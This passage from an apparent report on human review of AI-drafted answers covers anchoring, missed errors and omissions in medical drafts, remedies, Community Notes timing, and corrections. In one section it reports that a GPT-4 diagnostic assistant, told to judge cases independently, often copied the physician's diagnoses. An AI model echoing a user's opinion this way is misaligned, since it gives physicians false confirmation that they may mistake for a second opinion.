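In a study that Hu and colleagues include in their review, Tailor and colleagues compared answers to 21 typical patient questions written by retina specialists, generated by AI models, or drafted by GPT-4 and edited by the specialists. The edited answers ranked above both the specialists' own answers and all the unedited AI answers for quality, and second for empathy, behind the unedited answers from GPT-3.5, an older model. The specialists also reported that editing was quicker than writing. These results are encouraging, but they come from invented questions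 and only 13 specialists, who timed themselves.

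## Why do reviewers miss errors or add new ones?

The Dutch study of patient messages measured how much of the AI's draft doctors kept, but not whether they would notice a dangerous mistake in it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation, giving 20 American primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

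epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, they edited the draft but left the error in.

The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show that the drafts caused the misses. A physician might have forgotten the same warning without AI. But the simulation does suggest that physicians fix only about a third of errors like these.

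### Anchoring

*Anchoring* occurs when seeing an answer pulls a reviewer's judgement towards it. A physician who reads an unlabelled ECG has to consider every rhythm it could show. If the ECG is already labelled "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm), the physician may look for signs of that rhythm, find something that roughly fits, and stop.

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had physicians read ECGs with correct and incorrect computer interpretations. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, lists this experiment among those in which computer readings improved accuracy. The readings also caused mistakes, as the original paper's title indicates. If the computer is usually right, following it raises average accuracy, even if physicians also follow it when it is wrong.

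A wrong computer reading can affect treatment even when the physician's own interpretation looks sound. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a randomised trial in which 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) considered the same ECG. Of those whose copy carried a wrong computer reading, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The wrong reading had no detectable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG, so a hospital that checked only their written interpretations would have missed its effect on treatment. The trial used only one ECG, and the effect could be larger or smaller with others.

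Uncorrected readings also affect real patients' treatment. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, ECG software in one Swedish region wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 89 of 988 patients. Primary care physicians left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately.

Anchoring may not explain all 36, because some of the traces may have been hard for anyone to read. The same doubt applies to *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, a survey of 196 physicians. The odds of misreading atrial fibrillation were about 32 times higher when the automatic reading was wrong, but a trace that software misreads may well be hard for people to read too. The trial with residents avoids this problem because everyone saw the same trace.

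### Trust after a run of correct answers

A reviewer who has just approved ten correct answers tends to expect the eleventh to be correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that relied on this tendency. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

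When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the drop was smaller, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated most of these mammograms incorrectly.

Since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't separate the effects of trust and ordinary anchoring. The researchers could have separated them by showing half of the radiologists an obvious mistake early on.

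Ten correct answers in a row are also weaker evidence that an AI is reliable than they may seem, because an AI that is wrong one time in ten will still produce such a run about 35% of the time. Several hundred in a row would be much better evidence, but a reviewer who had seen them would have had little practice at spotting that AI's mistakes.

### Omissions

Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than visible errors, such as a wrong drug name, because nothing on the page points to them. If a reply to a patient leaves out a warning to go to hospital, the reviewer has to think of the warning themselves. Similarly, a teaching assistant has to notice what is missing from an essay that the AI has praised.

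*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of reviewers missing an omission. In the study, 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening in a video. On-screen text in one cooking video calls for half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both AI drafts used in the study left out. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, but only 6 of the 14 who edited an AI draft added it.

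The researchers chose this example after looking at the edits, so the gap may be larger than usual. But it includes a comparison with people working without AI, which the patient-message simulation lacked. Those people rarely overlooked the baking powder, so the drafts probably drew the editors' attention away from it. An editor may check each sentence of a draft against the video without looking for what the draft left out.

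Drafts can also help people notice things they would otherwise miss, and eight participants said this had happened to them. Whether a draft makes the final text more complete therefore depends on what the draft includes and what the editor would have noticed alone.

### Lack of time

Careful review takes time, and most of that time goes to answers that were already correct. Suppose an AI gets one in every 20 answers wrong and an instructor spends five minutes reviewing each answer. That is 100 minutes of review for each wrong answer. Skimming at one minute per answer would take only 20 minutes, and the result would be the same for the 19 correct answers. If the instructor misses the wrong one, they may not find out until a student complains.

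*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article about who should pay when medical AI causes harm, reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits all make people more likely to accept a computer's output uncritically.

A poor draft makes the shortage of time worse. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. A physician in a hurry then has to ignore the draft or check it less carefully than it needs.

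### The urge to change something

Reviewers may also feel they ought to change something, because returning a text unchanged can look lazy. Tempur-Pedic's salespeople were under similar pressure, and it might also have caused some of the harmful edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The audio describers made few obviously needless edits. Only about 2% of their edits (35) fell outside the purposes that Do and colleagues had listed, such as adding missing information or moving a description away from dialogue. The editing software contributed to 13 of those 35. After a describer changed the text, the software automatically set the video to pause for the description, and the describer sometimes forgot to change the setting back. But the listed purposes included minor rewording, whether or not it improved anything, so the true share of needless edits could be higher.

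Some edits meant as improvements introduced new errors. The AI described a plate of fritters with chilli sauce, and one editor wrote that they could be served with ketchup. The video shows only a red sauce, but the AI had taken "chilli sauce" from the text that accompanied the video on YouTube, which the editing software didn't display. The editor probably replaced a correct detail with a guess, and showing editors where the AI got the detail might have prevented this.

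### What changes when the draft is better?

Each participant in the audio-description study worked with two kinds of AI draft. The weaker drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene. The better ones came from GPT-4o, which was given professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and descriptions of earlier scenes. The times below cover only the easier videos, because nobody described the harder ones from scratch. The other columns cover all the videos.

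| Starting point | Average time | Deletions per session | Text edits per session | AI's share of the final description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 minutes | None | None | None |
| Weaker draft | 30.0 minutes | 11.3 | 5.6 | 67% |
| Better draft | 14.0 minutes | 1.1 | 2.4 | 93% |

With the weaker drafts, the editors mainly cleaned up the text. Of the passages they deleted, 83% repeated something in a nearby description. With the better drafts, they rewrote passages more often than they deleted them and changed much less overall.

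The editors also left in some subtle mistakes. The better draft for an origami video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for a neuroscience video gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a nerve cell, and only two of 15 editors changed that description at all.

Five of the eight people with the better draft added the missing baking powder, compared with one of the six with the weaker draft. This suggests that good drafts don't make editors careless, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The difference makes sense, because someone who has to delete a dozen repetitive passages has less attention left for an omission.

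A better draft may therefore lower the repair rate, because the remaining mistakes are harder, or raise it, because the editor has more time to find them. Poor wording can also survive a useful edit. One person added a missing action to a weaker draft about Disney's *Tangled* but kept the AI's references to Rapunzel as "the woman". Nobody rated the finished descriptions, so the study can't show how much starting from the better draft improved them.

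### Remedy: answer before seeing the AI's answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring is for reviewers to form their own opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps.

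In one group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave the AI the case and their answers. They read its analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also show physicians in both groups where they and the AI disagreed.

| How the physician worked | Average score |
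|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These are marks out of 19 converted to percentages, so 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were correct. Physicians scored reliably higher with either way of using the AI than with ordinary resources. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted the AI, so part of their rise to 82% could be due to having a second chance to think.

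The two orders did not differ reliably. Seeing the AI's answer first was 3 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test didn't account for each physician answering several cases. The result is only weak evidence that answering first may lower scores.

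Anchoring may still do harm. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians did with ordinary resources, so following it usually helped. Answering first should be most useful when the AI is wrong, and an average over cases that the AI mostly handled well is a poor measure of that benefit.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still give up a good one. After the physicians consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or 8%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using an earlier diagnostic system abandoned their own correct decision for its wrong advice in 6% of cases.

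### When the AI follows the physician

Having the physician answer first created another problem, because the AI could then see the physician's opinion. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that opinion, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times (48%). When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers, it did so only once in 29 cases (3%). Full agreement on the next steps was also more common, at 52% compared with 24%.

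A language model produces each word from all the text it has received, so text it has been told to ignore still influences its answer. Everett and colleagues also point to a common training method that rewards answers people like. People may prefer a model that agrees with them, so this training can encourage agreement over accuracy.

The danger is that a physician will treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion when it partly repeats the physician's own. The researchers decided to look for this only after noticing it in the transcripts, and their sample came from only two of the six cases, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss.

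The software can easily prevent this by giving the AI only the case and storing its answer before adding the physician's. That takes none of the physician's time and doesn't depend on the AI following an instruction. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might be better at ignoring the physician's opinion, but it would be safer not to show it.

Cases took longer when the physician answered first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first, though the difference could be due to chance. Without six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and statistically significant.

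Answering before seeing the AI's draft takes about a minute longer, which is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis. It makes much less sense for an X-ray report, because answering first would mean writing the report, and the draft would then save little or no time. Do and colleagues suggest a quicker approach for audio description, in which people watch the video once before they see the draft. Similarly, before opening the AI's reply to a patient, a doctor could note the two or three points the patient needs to know, which might also help with omissions. The idea wasn't tested in the audio-description study, where watching each two-minute video once would have added about two minutes.

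### Remedy: highlight the doubtful parts

Another approach is to direct reviewers to the parts of a draft most likely to be wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes showing the AI's uncertainty as one possible way to prevent overreliance, and Do and colleagues suggest highlighting passages that may need checking. Neither reports a measured result for this approach.

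Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, two of them wrong, and the software highlights four, including one of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted statements does a fifth of the work but can fix at most one of the two errors. If the highlighting makes the reviewer skim the rest, they may miss an error they would have caught in an unmarked draft. A fair test of highlighting would therefore need to count errors in both the highlighted and unhighlighted statements.

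A program like the one Mirrokni and colleagues trained might select which parts of an answer to highlight, but it can't highlight anything the answer leaves out. To catch omissions, it would need a list of what the answer should cover, such as the marking criteria for an essay.

### Remedy: ask for a reason

Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each change is meant to discourage needless edits. A physician who has to explain why a diagnosis should come off the list may decide to leave it there.

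But the rule doesn't help a reviewer who misses an error, and it makes approving an answer easier than correcting it. Suppose that on the calculus forum it cuts the damage rate from 5% to 2% and the repair rate from 50% to 40%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy after review would rise only from 86% to 86.4%, which is hardly worth the effort. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would rise from 92.75% to 95.1%, so review would no longer reduce accuracy.

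Those rates are invented, and neither the diagnosis trial nor the audio-description study tested such a rule. The rule should add little time if reviewers change few answers. If a reason takes 20 seconds to write and the instructor changes three answers in ten, the rule adds an average of six seconds per answer. But busy reviewers may learn to type "improved clarity" every time. Asking them to name the source they checked before approving an answer might catch more errors, but it would add work to every review.

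### Remedy: add a second reviewer

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each faulty draft. These figures allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer could add. If two of the physicians, picked at random, had checked the same draft separately, both would have missed the error between 41% and 55% of the time. That is better than one physician, who missed two-thirds of the errors, but a second check takes twice as much of the physicians' time and still lets through about half of the errors.

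The result could be worse if the second physician sees the version the first one approved. They could anchor on that answer and trust it because a colleague approved it. Keeping the reviews separate avoids this, but someone then has to settle any disagreements.

The second reviewer can be a computer program. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes a study by Jiang and colleagues in which one radiologist with computer assistance was more accurate than either one radiologist working alone or two reading independently. The computer was helping to check a human reading, so the result may not apply to a second program checking an AI's draft, especially if both programs tend to make the same mistakes.

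A second human reviewer is most likely to be worth the time if they know something the first doesn't, like the doctors who signed notes about patients they had met.

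## What happens to people who read the first version?

However good the reviewers are, a revision helps only the people who see it, so its overall benefit depends on when people read the answer.

Suppose a share F of readers arrive before the revision. If the first version is right with probability a and the revised version with probability R, the accuracy that readers receive is

F × a + (1 − F) × R

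On the calculus forum, review raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. If 70% of readers read an answer before the instructor reviews it, the average accuracy of the answers people read is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.818. Grading only the final answers would show a gain of 6 percentage points, but the average gain for readers would be 1.8 points.

F can differ a lot between readers of the same answer. It is close to 1 for students who asked the question, because they usually read the reply at once, and close to 0 for students who find the answer two months later while preparing for the exam. Review may therefore help people who search the archive a great deal but do almost nothing for the student who asked.

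### Publish now or make everyone wait?

If the forum held every answer until the instructor had checked it, all readers would get 0.86. Anyone who arrives after the review gets that anyway, so the choice matters only for the early readers. Waiting improves each early reader's chance of a right answer by R − a, and it is worthwhile when

(R − a) × H > D

H is how much worse it is to act on a wrong answer than on a right one, and D is the harm done by the delay, in the same units. If an hour's wait makes a student lose five minutes of work, the forum should hold the answer only if a mistake would set the student back more than 5/0.06, or about 83 minutes. A mistake in a practice exercise rarely does that much harm, but a wrong drug dose could do far more. If review lowers accuracy, as in the example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, people wait longer for worse answers.

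The rule assumes that a late answer is still useful. A student whose homework is due at ten can't wait until eleven and will have to guess. If the guess has an even chance of being right, the student is better off with an unreviewed answer that is right 80% of the time.

### How much spreads before the correction?

The social network X provides unusually good data on what happens to people who read the first version. Here the first version is a misleading post, and the revision is the Community Note that appears under it once enough raters agree. As with a provisional AI answer, people can read the first version before the revision appears.

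Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 got a public note. To estimate what would have happened without the note, they compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never became public. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the noted post's views, replies, likes and reposts until the note appeared.

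| Measure | Reduction after the note | Reduction in the total | Share that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a note cuts later reposts by 46.1% but the total by 11.6%, then without the note, later reposts would have made up about a quarter of the total. All the totals cover the period up to 48 hours after the note. Views match F most closely, though one person can view a post twice. About six in ten views came before the note.

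Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut its total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. The slowest notes seem to have drawn new attention to old posts, since views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected. Slaughter and colleagues warn that speed may not explain all of these differences. For example, raters may agree fastest on the most obvious falsehoods, and notes on those posts might work better regardless of when they appeared.

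Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They compared changes in reposting between posts that got a public note and matched posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts made after the note appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts over 36 hours by only 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, whereas half of a post's reposts typically came within 6.25 hours.

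The difference in period explains much of the gap between the 61.2% and the 46.1%. Slaughter and colleagues note that earlier estimates from Chuai's team for the same four months of 2023 ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) also found that reposts fell by almost half after a note, and by 16% to 21% overall. By contrast, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after X expanded the programme and found no significant effect. It suggests delay as a plausible reason.

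Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%. This estimate comes from a simulation, and there is little direct evidence about notes that fast because only 5.2% of the real notes appeared within four hours. Still, the gap between 14.9% and 52.3% suggests that X could gain more from faster notes than from better ones. The median delay was still more than 15 hours in late 2025, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

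Reposts measure what people do in public, and someone who stops sharing a claim may still believe it.

### Retracted claims that still influence people

People often keep using a claim after they learn it was wrong. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a typical experiment, people read a news story about a waterworks that shut down after many fish died. The story first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then reports that there is no evidence against it. Readers still tend to agree later that the company should take responsibility.

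There are two main explanations for why a retracted claim still influences readers. One is that both the claim and its retraction stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind more easily. The other is that readers build a mental picture of what happened and never fully remove the chemicals from it, because that would leave the dead fish unexplained.

Estimates of the effect's size vary widely. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence after correction (r = −0.05, where zero would mean no remaining influence). That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). But *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found a large remaining influence of 0.75 to 1.06 standard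 deviations. The effect may also depend on the topic. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still damages someone's reputation. One showed a small effect and the other two showed none.

Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found that correcting false claims about science had an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute the analysis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) have published a reply.

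These experiments typically use invented news stories, so their figures can't be applied directly to AI answers. A student who sees why 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit may give up the wrong rule more readily than a newspaper reader stops suspecting someone. The conditions that strengthen the effect are more useful to a designer. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when they were delayed, when people had met the claim several times, or when the claim came from a credible source. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, which is a reason for the same forum to issue both the answer and the correction.

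*Debunking* found that false claims persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for believing them. A student who has used a wrong rule in three exercises has probably done something similar. Correcting an answer quickly would therefore help early readers as well as later ones, because the early readers would have less time to build on the mistake.

### Do warning labels make readers more careful?

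Early readers see a label when they need it, whereas a correction comes too late for them. The label can make them better at rejecting wrong answers, or it may just make them trust every answer less.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and readers act on 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. They act on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the site labels all 100 "may be wrong" and readers then act on only 70% of each kind, they avoid 4 more wrong answers but miss 16 more right ones. If the site instead labels only 25 doubtful answers, 15 of them wrong, and readers react to the label in the same way, they avoid 3 more wrong answers and miss only 2 more right ones.

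"Not yet reviewed" works like the first label when every new answer carries it. It becomes more informative once readers can compare reviewed answers with unreviewed ones, if review makes answers more accurate. An answer without a label may also look safer than it is. Slaughter and colleagues raise this possibility for posts without notes, though they couldn't test it with their data.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. With an AI that is nearly always right, the same drop in agreement could lower accuracy.

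Labels that only identify content as AI-generated give readers less information for judging it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which such labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Since true AI statements lose credibility along with false ones, the effect is closer to a general loss of trust.

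Whether readers agree with an answer or think it is accurate doesn't show whether they checked it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and changing course. Most of the studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly.

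The position of a label may matter too. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read the waterworks story, in which each statement came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. The source's credibility affected readers' later judgements only if they learned it before reading the statement. A site should therefore probably put "not yet reviewed" above an answer, where readers see it first. The experiment didn't test review labels, but moving one takes little work.

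Readers' objections could help a site decide which answers to label. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of the misleading posts studied had a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote the first note. Posts that later got a public note had a median of 15.5 such comments, while posts that never attracted a note or a request for one had a median of four by a comparable time, so a single comment would be a poor trigger for a label. A forum could mark an answer "disputed" after several objections, hours before the instructor arrives, but this would miss errors too subtle for students to notice.

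Warning readers in advance usually does less to correct their beliefs than rebutting the error afterward. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between rebuttals and more accurate beliefs, compared with 0.16 for warnings. But a warning reaches everyone who reads the answer, while a rebuttal may reach only 30% of them, so a site has good reason to use both.

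### Notify earlier readers

Suppose the forum notifies the earlier readers listed in its record of a change, and a share q of them see the notice and adopt the revised answer. Readers then receive

a + (R − a)(1 − F + Fq)

With F at 0.7 and q at 0.5, the calculus forum's readers get 0.839 instead of 0.818, which is 65% of the improvement instead of 30%.

The forum shouldn't send a notice for every edit, because people who get one for each punctuation fix will stop opening them. Notices can also spread a reviewer's mistakes. In the calculus example, the instructor corrected 10 wrong answers but also changed 4 correct answers to wrong ones, so 4 of the 14 notices would give readers a wrong answer in place of a correct one. A second instructor could check those 14 changes before the notices go out, which would take far less time than checking all 100 answers twice.

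There is little evidence on what happens when readers of an AI answer are notified that it has been corrected. The closest result is from *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), which found that short "accuracy reminders" made a correction's effects last significantly longer. Those reminders reinforced a correction that people had already seen, so the result doesn't show how many people would open a first notice, or how many would change work they thought they had finished.

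### Explain what changed

Early readers who come back on their own need to see that the answer has changed. Deleting a wrong answer protects later readers but leaves earlier ones with no explanation. Chuai and colleagues found that a public note on a post raised by 94.3% the odds that its author would delete it. Someone who saw the post before then may never learn why it disappeared. A student who finds an AI reply missing from a forum can't tell whether it was false or just too complicated.

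A change note should also give the reason for the change. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* likewise reports that refutations, which supply an alternative explanation, work better than bare retractions. On the calculus forum, "This answer was incorrect" is a bare retraction. A better note would include the evidence the instructor recorded for the change.

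*Debunking* found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger corrective effects, but also with more persistence of the original claim. Repeating the mistake at length may help readers remember it, so the note should state the old answer briefly and devote most of its length to the new one.

### Recall results that people have acted on

Publishing a correction may not be enough when others have built on the original. Scientific journals retract faulty papers publicly, yet researchers go on citing them. *What difference might retractions make?* examined 229 meta-analyses that had cited a retracted study, and 68% had cited it at least a year after the retraction. In 53% of that group, the researchers cited the study as a candidate for inclusion in their analysis.

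A recall goes further than a notice because someone contacts the person affected and finds out what they have done. The Northwestern hospital did this when it called back the patient after a first reading missed their collapsed lung. A hospital that keeps both versions of each report could measure how well its recalls work by recording how many patients it reaches, how long that takes and how many still benefit from a change of treatment. Recalls are worth the effort only for corrections that would change a decision.

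### Hold back what can't be undone

A recall comes too late once a surgeon has removed the wrong organ or a lawyer has missed a deadline. In these cases, H in the waiting rule is very large, so even a small improvement in accuracy justifies a delay. But a system could delay only the riskier information. For example, it could immediately publish a general explanation of a drug but hold the dose until a pharmacist has checked it, or explain a legal term but hold advice on whether to sign a contract.

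Holding an answer until a reviewer approves it keeps F at zero, so no experiment is needed to find its effect on what people read. Researchers do need to measure what people do while they wait, since some will give up and others will ask a chatbot that has no reviewer. Caddy's advisers waited about four minutes for an approved answer, which is a reasonable wait before advising someone about a debt. A wait of up to 24 hours, as at EPFL, could lead people to look elsewhere, so a forum that holds back risky answers also needs a reviewer on call for them.
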